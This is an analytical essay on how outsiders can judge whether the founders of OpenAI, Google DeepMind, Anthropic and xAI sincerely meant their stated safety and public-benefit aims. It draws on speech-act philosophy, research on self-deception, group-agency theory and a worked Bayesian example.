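# Judging the sincerity of AI safety organisations and their founders

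## The organisations, their stated aims and the doubts about them

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All four have pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Their founders all gave a reason other than profit for building it. They said they wanted AI to be safe, open to everyone, good for humanity as a whole, or a means of understanding the universe. Each organisation is now a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or part of one.

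Critics conclude from that distance that some founders never meant what they said, or that they once meant it but no longer do. The founders mostly answer that they still mean it and that the work takes a lot of money. Outsiders can't observe the founders' intentions directly, so they have to judge from public statements, a few private papers, later conduct, what the founders did or did not give up, and the word of people who worked with them.

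### Four organisations

DeepMind is the oldest. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century. Early investors included Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on AI risk. Google bought the company in 2014 and agreed, at the founders' request, to set up an ethics board. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs and which builds the Gemini models. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all of it, so Alphabet's management now has final authority, whatever the three founders intended in 2010.

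The founders of OpenAI were reacting to Google's lead. After months of discussion they concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI, according to the summary of facts in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against his former partners. The judge counted four founders: Musk; Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a Google deep-learning researcher. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release of 11 December 2015, in which Brockman and Sutskever named seven more engineers and scientists as founding members. "The founders" can therefore mean four people or eleven, and a charge of insincerity that fits one of them may not fit the rest.

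Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would be a nonprofit whose goal was "to advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", free of any need to earn a return. They said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In Conn's copy of the statement, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website a day later. By June 2026 the version on the company's site, OpenAI (2015), had "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It is unclear who removed "safely", when or why. An editor may have been tidying a clumsy phrase, so the change is weak evidence by itself, but it means that quotations of the founding statement can differ.

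OpenAI was funded by donations at first. Brockman and Sutskever listed nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services, who had together committed $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Musk was one of the largest donors. According to the court order on FindLaw, he gave about $38 million, of which $12.7 million went on office rent.

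OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015 and has changed its legal form twice since. In March 2019 its leaders added a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company, saying they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Under the terms that OpenAI (2019) announced, the first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July and a further $10 billion in January 2023. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Announcing the change in *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control and held equity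 worth about $130 billion. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27%, or around $135 billion, slightly more than the foundation's.

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026, when O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, gave its value as $852 billion. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed that to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, the company has been seeking private money. It cut its target from $30 billion in September to no more than $20 billion, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reported on 2 December that it was still having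 trouble closing the round.

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. They started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In the company's first funding announcement (Anthropic, 2021), Dario Amodei said its goal was research that would lead to "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", which it would then deploy "in a way that benefits people". Capability was part of the stated aim from the beginning, which counts against the accusation that the founders abandoned pure safety research.

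Anthropic was never a nonprofit either. It is a public benefit corporation, and Willison (2026) compared the purpose clauses in the certificates it filed in Delaware. The 2021 clause committed it to develop advanced AI responsibly for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; the later certificates have "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), the company has to balance that purpose against its shareholders' interests. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, which included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which Anthropic put at $580 million.

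The sums have since grown much larger. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A photograph in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows all seven co-founders at the opening bell: the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that a special "Class F" share will let the co-founders largely run the company indefinitely.

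Musk launched xAI, the youngest of the four, in 2023 as a competitor to OpenAI, whose board he had left in February 2018. xAI's stated aim is to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that a sufficiently curious AI would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital joined a $6 billion funding round in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in early 2026 and went public that June. O'Brien reported that SpaceX had pitched itself as an AI-focused space company during a tour of investors before the listing.

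People have doubted the sincerity of these organisations almost since they were founded. In March 2018 Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk made much the same complaint in his lawsuit, which the court dismissed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. OpenAI's side replied that he was trying to help xAI. Doubts about Anthropic are more recent and concern its prospectus and stock market listing. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger of AI "quite a lot" to make the company sound like a normal business, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) presented the pressure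 for profit after the listing as a test of the company's founding commitment.

### Kept, changed or never meant

There are three possible explanations for each of these histories. The founders may have meant the stated aim and still mean it (aim kept). They may have meant it and later given it up, suddenly or gradually (aim changed). Or they may never have meant it, and used it to attract staff, donors or goodwill (insincere from the start). The answer can differ between founders of the same company, and between parts of the same aim. For example, a founder could give up on openness but keep safety as an aim.

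Mixed motives can accompany any of the three. A motive is why a person acts, and an intention is what the person plans to do, so a founder who fully intends to build safe AI may also want to be rich, famous or first. Similarly, a founder who misleads donors about the plan might do so partly out of real concern for humanity, having decided that donors would not understand.

Anthropic's public record shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the three explanations apart. In May 2021 Dario Amodei said that the company would "concentrate on research in the immediate term", and five and a half years later it held the largest share offering in history. A defender will point to the words "immediate term", and add that studying the safety of the largest models requires having them, which costs more than any donor will give. Someone who thinks the aim changed will say that the research lab of 2021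 was real and that customers, rivals and investors gradually turned it into something else. A cynic will say that safety was always the pitch, because it set a new company apart from OpenAI and appealed to backers such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, who fund work on AI risk. All three would have expected research first, then products, then a listing, so that sequence gives very little reason to favour one explanation over the others.

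A founder's own statement of the plan would be much stronger evidence, provided the founder made it at the time and had nobody to impress. Examples would be an email from the founding month in which one founder told another that the nonprofit was a front, or one in which they agreed to turn down money that threatened the mission. Both conditions matter because people remember their past intentions in ways that suit them now, and founders write to donors, recruits and judges to persuade them.

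Few people write down a plan to deceive, and many founders have no settled plan to write down. Those who do write one down seldom publish it, so outsiders normally see it only after a leak or a court order, and then only the part that somebody chose to release. OpenAI is the main exception, because Musk's lawsuit made public founders' emails and Brockman's private notes. But the notes that have drawn the most attention date from 2017, almost two years after the founding, so they are only indirect evidence of what Brockman wanted in 2015.

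### Four charges that are easy to confuse

Public argument about these companies often combines four accusations that each need separate proof: that they lied, that they changed, that they broke a promise, and that they also wanted money. Musk's case against OpenAI included most of them. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that he accused Altman and Brockman of deceiving him, breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves.

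"They lied" means that the founders, when they spoke, said something they did not believe or promised something they did not intend to do. Of the four claims, only this one accuses them of insincerity, and it is the hardest to prove because a later change of course is not enough. The lie need not date from the founding. A founder could have believed in the nonprofit in 2015, lost faith in it by 2017 and lied about it then.

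Founders who change their organisation's aim may have been honest about both the old aim and the new one. If they are to blame for something, it is usually for failing to tell the people who had relied on the old aim, or for telling them too late.

A critic can show that founders broke a promise by comparing their words with their conduct, without knowing what they were thinking. But this works only if they made a promise with clear terms. Altman and OpenAI maintained in court that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. OpenAI (2024) also published emails to show that Musk himself had questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before the public launch. Whether someone kept a promise also doesn't settle whether they were sincere, since sincere people do break promises when circumstances turn against them, and an insincere person may keep one because the consequences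 of breaking it would be too serious.

The charge that founders are motivated by money is often the easiest to support. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion. That is a very good reason to check what he said about the company's structure after discussion of a for-profit began. It is much weaker evidence about his motives in December 2015, when he joined a nonprofit that had no shares to give him.

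## What sincerity means for a founder and for an organisation

A founder is insincere when what he says doesn't match what he believes or intends. In the usual account, from the philosopher John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), a person who asserts something expresses a belief, and a person who promises something expresses an intention to do it. A founder who says that his company's models are safe is insincere if he thinks they aren't. One who promises to publish the company's research is insincere if he doesn't intend to when he makes the promise.

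Founding statements mix promises, forecasts and other kinds of speech, so the test of sincerity changes from sentence to sentence. When Brockman and Sutskever launched OpenAI, they came close to promising to share its patents, which was insincere only if they did not intend to share them. They also forecast that OpenAI would spend little in its first few years, which was insincere only if they expected it to spend more.

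It isn't always obvious which kind of speech a sentence belongs to. In *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*, Skinner (2002), a historian of political thought, gives the example of a policeman who tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin. The skater can understand every word without knowing what the policeman is doing in saying it. The policeman is warning the skater only if he means his words as a warning and means the skater to take them as one. But Skinner adds that people will inevitably sometimes hear a warning the speaker didn't intend.

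The same thing can happen with promises. Suppose a founder tells a donor, "We are a nonprofit." The donor may reasonably hear a promise to remain one, while the founder means only to describe the legal form. If the company later converts, the donor has a fair complaint about how the founder spoke, but the founder did not make a false promise, because he made no promise. Altman's defence in court, that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, depends on this distinction.

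### Misleading and not caring

Founders can also mislead people without stating anything false. For example, a journalist might ask whether the company plans to convert, and a founder who has already drafted the papers might reply, "We're proud to be a nonprofit." In *Lying and Insincerity*, Stokke judges sincerity by comparing everything a speaker communicates with what the speaker consciously thinks, so false suggestions like this count as insincere. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that people can also be insincere by withholding thoughts they believe to be true, which Stokke discusses less. Withholding may be more common for companies, since a founder who has changed the plan can stop mentioning the old one.

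Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986, according to the magazine Inside Story) describes a speaker, the bullshitter, who has no belief for his words to match or contradict. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* (2018) summarises Frankfurt's view that the liar takes care not to speak the truth, whereas the bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true or false.

A founder might put "for the benefit of all humanity" on the website because it sounds right, without ever asking himself whether the company's plans would do that. He isn't lying, because he doesn't think the phrase is false, but he isn't sincere either, because he doesn't believe it. Mission statements seem especially prone to this because their phrases are so broad that a person can repeat them for years without forming a view about them. A founder who spoke like this from the beginning belongs under "insincere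 from the start", although what he did is far milder than the plot critics usually have in mind.

### Why a selfish motive doesn't make a promise insincere

An intention is part of what makes an act the act it is, while a motive explains why someone did it. The policeman's remark is a warning because he intends to warn, whether he does so out of kindness or to avoid the paperwork that would follow a drowning. Changing his motive from one to the other wouldn't change what he is doing. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, explains that Skinner's school objected to historians, including Marxists, who confused intentions with motives and so reduced what a writer meant to what the writer stood to gain. Lamb also thinks Skinner confuses the two in his later work.

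A founder's promise is sincere if he intends to keep it, whatever his motive for making it. Critics of AI companies overlook this when they argue that a founder wanted to be rich and therefore never meant to benefit anyone else. Suppose a founder wants a donor's $10 million and promises that the company will stay a nonprofit. If he plans to keep it a nonprofit, the promise is sincere, however greedy he is. Builders and plumbers make promises for money every day, and most of them intend to do the work. Conversely, a founder who promises donors openness while planning secrecy is lying to them, even if his only aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

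Motives still matter as evidence. Skinner says that finding that someone had a motive for an act strengthens the suspicion that he intended it. He also suggests checking whether the person held the beliefs that the intention would require, and whether his other views fit with it. Nobody can intend to protect the world from a danger he doesn't believe in, and Legg's 2011 remark about the risk from AI means that he passes the first check. This is only a modest point in his favour, because a person can believe in a danger and still do little about it.

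### How well founders know their own minds

So far we have assumed that the founder knows what he thinks and what moves him. Psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about what moves them. The best-known paper on the subject is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everybody denied it.

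Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour by picking a cause that seems plausible, such as the quality of the knit, rather than by observing the actual cause through introspection. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause is also the real one. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies didn't show that people could never report accurately. Critics later objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and found signs of self-knowledge when they reanalysed one of the studies. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, a discussion of introspection research, contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Ericsson and Simon (1984), who thought verbal reports were a rich source of data when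 combined with other kinds.

Even if the pessimists are right, the stocking study only shows that people can be wrong about why they chose something. The shoppers still knew which pair they had picked. Similarly, a founder can be wrong about why he wants to run an AI company and still know that he plans to run it. Poor self-knowledge therefore undermines statements of motive ("I'm doing this for humanity") more than promises ("we will publish our research"), and a founder may sincerely state a motive and be mistaken about it.

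People also misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who all agreed, joined by a fourth student whom the researchers had secretly briefed to argue the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came out against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their view. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their answers accurately.

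If a single discussion can do this to a teenager, ten years of running a company could plausibly do it to a founder. A founder who says in 2026 that he had always expected to need a for-profit arm may be honestly misremembering. A disillusioned co-founder can also make the opposite error and remember the beginning as purer than it was.

These errors need not serve anyone's interests. Self-deception is more suspicious because the person comes to believe something that suits him, against his own evidence. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that humans evolved the capacity for it because it helps them deceive others. A conscious liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, and his nervousness may give him away. Someone who has first convinced himself avoids both problems, and other people may also punish him less if they find out.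 If they are right, a founder's obvious conviction is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-deception would produce the same conviction in someone with a lot to gain from persuading investors.

The journal printed several replies with the paper. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, thought that self-deception benefits people directly, even without an audience, and may have evolved for that reason. *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) pointed out that listeners should also have evolved to better resist speakers whose confidence rests on self-deception.

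Another reply matters more for sincerity. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) pointed out that what self-deceivers say often differs from what they believe. They suggested that some self-deceptive statements are a kind of signal to oneself, which would explain why people repeat them almost as a ritual. A founder who opens every meeting by reciting the mission might be trying to convince himself as much as the staff. Von Hippel and Trivers's self-deceiver speaks sincerely because he believes his story, but if McKay and colleagues are right, many self-deceivers only half believe theirs.

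Philosophers disagree about how to classify self-deceived founders. Stokke treats insincerity as a matter of conscious attitudes, not deeper motivations, so a founder who consciously believes in his mission would count as sincere. Unnsteinsson, in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious states can also determine whether someone speaks sincerely. That may well be true in some cases, but outsiders already struggle to find out what a founder consciously thought, so it's more practical to call a self-deceived founder sincere and to blame him, where he deserves it, for how he formed the belief.

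Frankfurt ended his essay with a more drastic conclusion. He thought that people who had lost confidence in objective truth had given up trying to get things right (Harper's, *Frankfurt on Bullshit*, 2008), and were trying to be true to themselves instead. But he also thought that people's natures are less stable than other things and no easier to know. Insofar as that is so, he wrote, "sincerity itself is bullshit" (quoted in Batista, *On Bullshit*, 2020). This is a fair warning about a founder who offers his good character as a guarantee. It is a much weaker objection to judging a founder's sincerity by his promises, because he can be thoroughly confused about his deeper nature and still know whether he has told the lawyers to start converting the company.

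### Reasons that an audience will accept

In *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as words people use to justify their actions to others, rather than as what moves them to act. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls this shift radical. People usually ask for a motive only when an action surprises or troubles them, and the person who acted answers with a type of reason that this audience accepts. Peters similarly observes in *Motives and Motivation* that, in ordinary language, we ask for someone's motive when the action needs justifying as well as explaining.

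A founder of an AI company speaks to several such audiences. Researchers who worry about AI accept safety as a reason for founding a company, but may not accept wealth. Investors want to hear about growth. A founder with mixed motives can tell each group the truth and leave out the part it would dislike, so giving them different reasons doesn't prove that he is lying to either. But the reasons he gives a group are partly evidence of what that group will accept.

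A cynic might go further and ignore what founders say about their ideals. The historian Lewis Namier treated politicians this way. According to Skinner's *Moral principles and social change* (2012), Namier claimed that politicians' professed principles are rationalisations after the event and therefore play no part in causing their actions. Keane's *More Theses on the Philosophy of History* describes a less sweeping position, in which professed intentions may be either genuine motives or rationalisations that make conduct look legitimate.

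Mills gives a good reason for rejecting Namier's second claim even where the first is true. People consider beforehand how they would justify an action, and they avoid some actions because they could not justify them. A founder who talks about safety purely to attract staff will still find it awkward to cancel the safety team, since the staff he attracted will ask why. Mills also noticed that a person may begin an action for one reason, pick up a second as an excuse, and end up partly motivated by the second. An insincere founder could become sincere in this way.

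Mills's approach has a drawback. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) argues that sociologists later neglected motive because they had replaced the study of what actions mean to people with the study of how people talk about motives. Anyone who wants to know whether a founder meant what he said has to look at more than how he talked about his motives.

### A founder who decides he has to lead

A founder might start an AI company because he thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and tell recruits and donors that it will study safety and won't race anyone. Three years later, a rival he considers careless has the best models, and he changes his mind. He reasons that somebody will build AGI soon whatever his company does, and that whoever is in front will set the standards for the rest and have some time to spare for precautions. He thinks the rival would waste that position, so his own company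 has to be in front, which will take billions of dollars and faster releases.

If he consciously believes all this, he is sincere when he says that he is racing for the sake of safety. His earlier promise not to race was sincere too. He still aims for safety but has given up on staying out of the race. He becomes insincere only if he goes on telling recruits that the company won't race after he has decided that it will. The most important period for an accuser is therefore between his private change of mind and his public announcement of it.

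He will also become rich and famous if the plan works. Every step of his argument suits him, which is a reason to check for self-deception, though it doesn't make him a liar. Each step should be judged on the evidence he had. He may have had plenty of evidence that others would build AGI anyway. He probably had the least for the final step, from "a careful company should lead" to "mine should". He is comparing the rival's visible mistakes with his own good intentions, and given Nisbett and Wilson's work, he has little reason to trust his own view of his motives.

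OpenAI was founded in response to Google, and xAI in response to OpenAI. Rival founders may each believe that the world is safest with their own company in front. At most one of them can be right, but all of them may be sincere.

It would help to know what the founder would do if the rival adopted stricter safety rules than his and kept to them. If he then slowed down or offered to cooperate, safety was probably one of his real reasons for wanting to lead, but if he found a new reason to lead within the week, it probably wasn't. He might not know in advance which he would do.

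### Whose aim is the company's aim?

People say that "OpenAI promised" or "Anthropic believes", but a company has no mind in which to look for a belief. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make sense of such talk, which lead to different conclusions about the same events. Suppose an AI nonprofit has 200 employees. Its three founders, Ana, Bert and Carol, make up the board, and they disagree about whether it should become a for-profit company. In March the board secretly resolves to convert it. In June its spokesman, who doesn't know about the decision, assures reporters that it will remain a nonprofit. He believes what he says, and so do all the employees. Was the nonprofit insincere?

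#### Adding up the members

The simplest view is that a group's beliefs and aims are just those of its members. Anthony Quinton defended it in *Social Objects* (1975), arguing that when people ascribe a state of mind to a group, they are indirectly ascribing it to the members. On a head count the company was sincere, since 200 employees and the spokesman believed the statement and only three people knew better. That can't be right, because the 200 had no say in the matter. One could count only the founders, but the obvious reason for excluding everyone else is that the founders have the power to decide, and that reason depends on the company's structure, not on adding up its members' beliefs.

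The view does help anyone judging founders, because it ties a charge of insincerity to particular people. If Ana argued against the conversion at every meeting, then saying that "the founders never believed in the nonprofit" is unfair to her, whatever the company did.

#### Following the decision procedure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who has authority over what and rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's and not merely that of the people who made it. On his account, when a decision goes through the proper channels and fits established policy, the corporation has acted for its own reasons, even if its directors voted as they did for private reasons, such as a hope of promotion.

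On French's view, the invented company intended to convert from March onwards, because its board had authority and passed a resolution. Its statement in June therefore did not match its intention, whether or not the spokesman was honest.

But people can avoid procedures. Suppose that Bert and Carol had settled the matter over dinner and put off the vote until July. On a strict reading of French, the company had no intention in June of converting, so the spokesman's statement was accurate. Read this way, the theory is too generous to directors, because they could make the company count as honest by not writing down what they had decided.

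Official documents are poor evidence of what the people in charge of an organisation will do next, but they may still be evidence of the organisation's own aims. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity. On French's account, that is evidence of a corporate aim even if every founder has privately stopped caring about it.

#### When the group's view is nobody's view

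Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), hold that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and aims, keeps them reasonably consistent and acts on them. They don't suppose that it has a mind separate from its members. Their argument starts from a problem with voting, which the invented board can illustrate. The founders agree that the company should convert if and only if staying at the frontier of AI will take billions of dollars and staying there makes AI safer. They judge the matter as follows.

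| | Staying at the frontier will take billions | Staying there makes AI safer | The company should convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Bert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each founder's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The board accepts both reasons for converting by two votes to one, but rejects the conversion by the same margin. More votes of the same kind won't help. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, for connected questions of this sort, no voting procedure can all at once accept every consistent set of opinions that members might bring, weigh all members equally, settle every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

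One common solution is to vote on the reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows from them. If the board does this, the company will convert, although two of its three founders think it shouldn't. Nobody has lied or changed their mind. On this view an organisation can give up an aim that most of its founders still hold, so "aim changed" may correctly describe the company and "aim kept" Ana and Carol. A critic who infers the founders' wishes from the company's conduct will be wrong about Ana and Carol.

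List and Pettit would ask whether the company is acting steadily on its decision. If it has hired bankers and told its lawyers to draft the papers, it plans to convert, even if Bert and Carol never held a formal vote. This test handles the secret dinner better than French's account does, but it works less well for very young organisations. A group of eleven people with a press release and no settled way of making decisions may not yet have aims of its own, in which case we can only sensibly ask about the sincerity of its members.

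#### Can a company lie through an honest spokesman?

Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that a group lies when it states something it believes is false and intends the statement to deceive its audience. A group can make a statement through a spokesman who has the authority to speak for it on that subject. Its beliefs depend largely on its operative members, those whose position gives them a say in the matter, and a significant share of them must hold a belief for the group to hold it.

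The company in the example meets the first two conditions, because the spokesman had the authority and all three directors knew that what he said was false. The third condition depends on why nobody had told him. If the directors deliberately didn't tell him so that he would be convincing, they used his honesty to deceive the reporters, and the company lied although he did not. If they forgot to brief him, the company made a false statement through carelessness. Its conduct became worse than careless when the directors read the newspapers and decided not to correct them.

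On Lackey's account, an organisation also cannot make a claim sincere merely by agreeing to adopt it as its position. Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, think that a group believes whatever its members have jointly committed to treating as its view. Lackey objects with the case of a tobacco company whose directors know that smoking is dangerous but agree to adopt the position that it is safe. If joint commitment were enough for belief, the company would believe that smoking is safe and could say so without lying. The same objection applies to an AI company whose executives agree on a public statement about a model's safety that they privately think is false.

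Her definition is easy to apply to an organisation run by three directors, but harder when it isn't clear who the operative members are. In a large company, the head of safety might know that the company can't keep a promise, while the chief executive has avoided finding out and the board has never asked. Any judgement of the company's sincerity then depends on whose job it was to know.

A spokesman who doesn't know the truth can mislead people without showing any sign of guilt. Keeping him ignorant therefore helps a company in roughly the way that von Hippel and Trivers think self-deception helps a person. This makes the evident honesty of whoever speaks for a company weak evidence about the company, particularly where someone else makes the final decisions. Hassabis may mean everything he says about safety, but his sincerity is weak evidence of what Alphabet's management would do if safety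 became expensive.

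## How evidence bears on motive

To judge whether an embarrassing fact about a founder supports an accusation, an outsider has to compare how probable that fact would be under each rival explanation. If the founder of an AI safety company buys a mansion, for example, the purchase fits an accusation of greed. But a rich founder who cares a great deal about safety might well buy one too, so the purchase barely helps an outsider tell which kind of founder this is.

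### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change the probability of each explanation. It starts from a prior, the probability someone gives an explanation before seeing the evidence. That person multiplies each explanation's prior by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

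For two explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence, E, the rule has a shorter form:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the evidence doesn't change how probable A is relative to B. If it is 10, A becomes ten times as probable relative to B as it was before.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, apply the rule to political history. They advise researchers to imagine a world where an explanation is true, ask how surprising the evidence would be there, and then do the same for its rivals. The rivals have to be specific. In their example, the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is fairly weak evidence against A if the only other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it, but much stronger evidence if the only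 other suspect is a stranger. The explanation "somebody else did it" is too vague to give the glove any definite probability.

"The founders were sincere" is vague in the same way. It covers founders who still hold the stated aim and founders who have since given it up, and the two groups would behave very differently.

### A worked example

Suppose the founders of an AI organisation promised to put safety before profit. Before looking at its conduct, an outsider gives a probability of 0.4 that the founders have kept this aim, 0.4 that they have changed it, and 0.2 that they were insincere from the start. Then the organisation abandons the aim. The outsider judges that this had a probability of 0.1 if the founders still meant their promise, since investors or a board can overrule them, and 0.9 if they had changed their minds or never meant it.

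The outsider later learns of a note from the founding month in which a founder describes a plan to abandon the aim once the money is in. A sincere founder would hardly ever write this, except perhaps as a joke or while imagining how things might go wrong, so the outsider gives the note a probability of 0.02 if the founders were sincere. Most insincere founders wouldn't write it down either, so its probability is only 0.2 if they were insincere.

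| | Aim kept | Aim changed | Insincere from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability of abandoning the aim | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prior × probability | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| After the organisation abandons its aim (products divided by 0.58) | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Probability of the note | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| After the note | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

When the organisation abandons its aim, the probability of insincerity rises from 0.2 to 0.31, but only because "aim kept" becomes less probable. Insincerity remains half as probable as "aim changed".

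Critics of AI companies often spend most of their effort on this step. They show that a company has stopped publishing, taken investors' money or loosened its rules, and conclude that its founders were frauds. In this example, no amount of such evidence can raise the probability that the founders were insincere above one third, because sincere founders who later changed their minds would have done the same things.

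The note does separate sincere founders from insincere ones. Its likelihood ratio is 10, and it raises the probability of insincerity to 0.82. It is strong evidence because sincere founders would write such a note far less often than insincere ones. But most insincere founders would never write one either, so not finding a note is only weak evidence of sincerity. If the outsider had searched all the founders' papers after the organisation abandoned its aim and found no such note, the probability of insincerity would have fallen only from 0.31 to 0.27.

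The result also depends on the priors. Someone who began with a probability of 0.05 for insincerity, and split the rest evenly between the other two explanations, would end up at 0.49 after seeing the same conduct and note. Fairfield and Charman suggest running the calculation with several priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own. They also admit that putting numbers on this sort of evidence involves a lot of arbitrariness. But two people can still use the numbers to find where they disagree. They may read the note the same way and differ only in how much they trusted the founders to begin with.

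### Evidence that somebody went looking for

Suppose the outsider again starts with a 0.31 probability of insincerity, but the new evidence is more common than the note. An opponent in a lawsuit obtains thousands of pages of the founders' messages, searches them, and publishes the worst line he can find: "Imagine what we'd be worth without this charity stuff." That many pages are quite likely to contain something that sounds damaging. The outsider puts the probability that the opponent would find such a line at 0.5 if the founders had meant the aim, whether or not they later changed it, and at 0.8 if they never had. The probability of insincerity rises only to 0.42, and "aim changed" is still the most probable explanation, at 0.52.

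Because of a selection effect, a damaging line from a founder's writing is weaker evidence of insincerity when somebody with an interest in the outcome picked it out than when it was found by chance. Suppose a sincere founder writes something that sounds terrible on one page in 1,000, and an insincere founder on three pages in 1,000. Finding such a line on a randomly chosen page gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of insincerity. But an opponent who reads 3,000 pages has a 95% chance of finding at least one such line if the founder is sincere, and is almost certain to find one if he isn't, so the likelihood ratio drops to about 1.05.

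How a statement became public is part of the evidence. Fairfield and Charman similarly count the fact that a researcher learned of something as part of what has to be explained. They also recommend treating testimony as "this person said X" rather than as X, so that the analysis includes the person's reasons for saying it.

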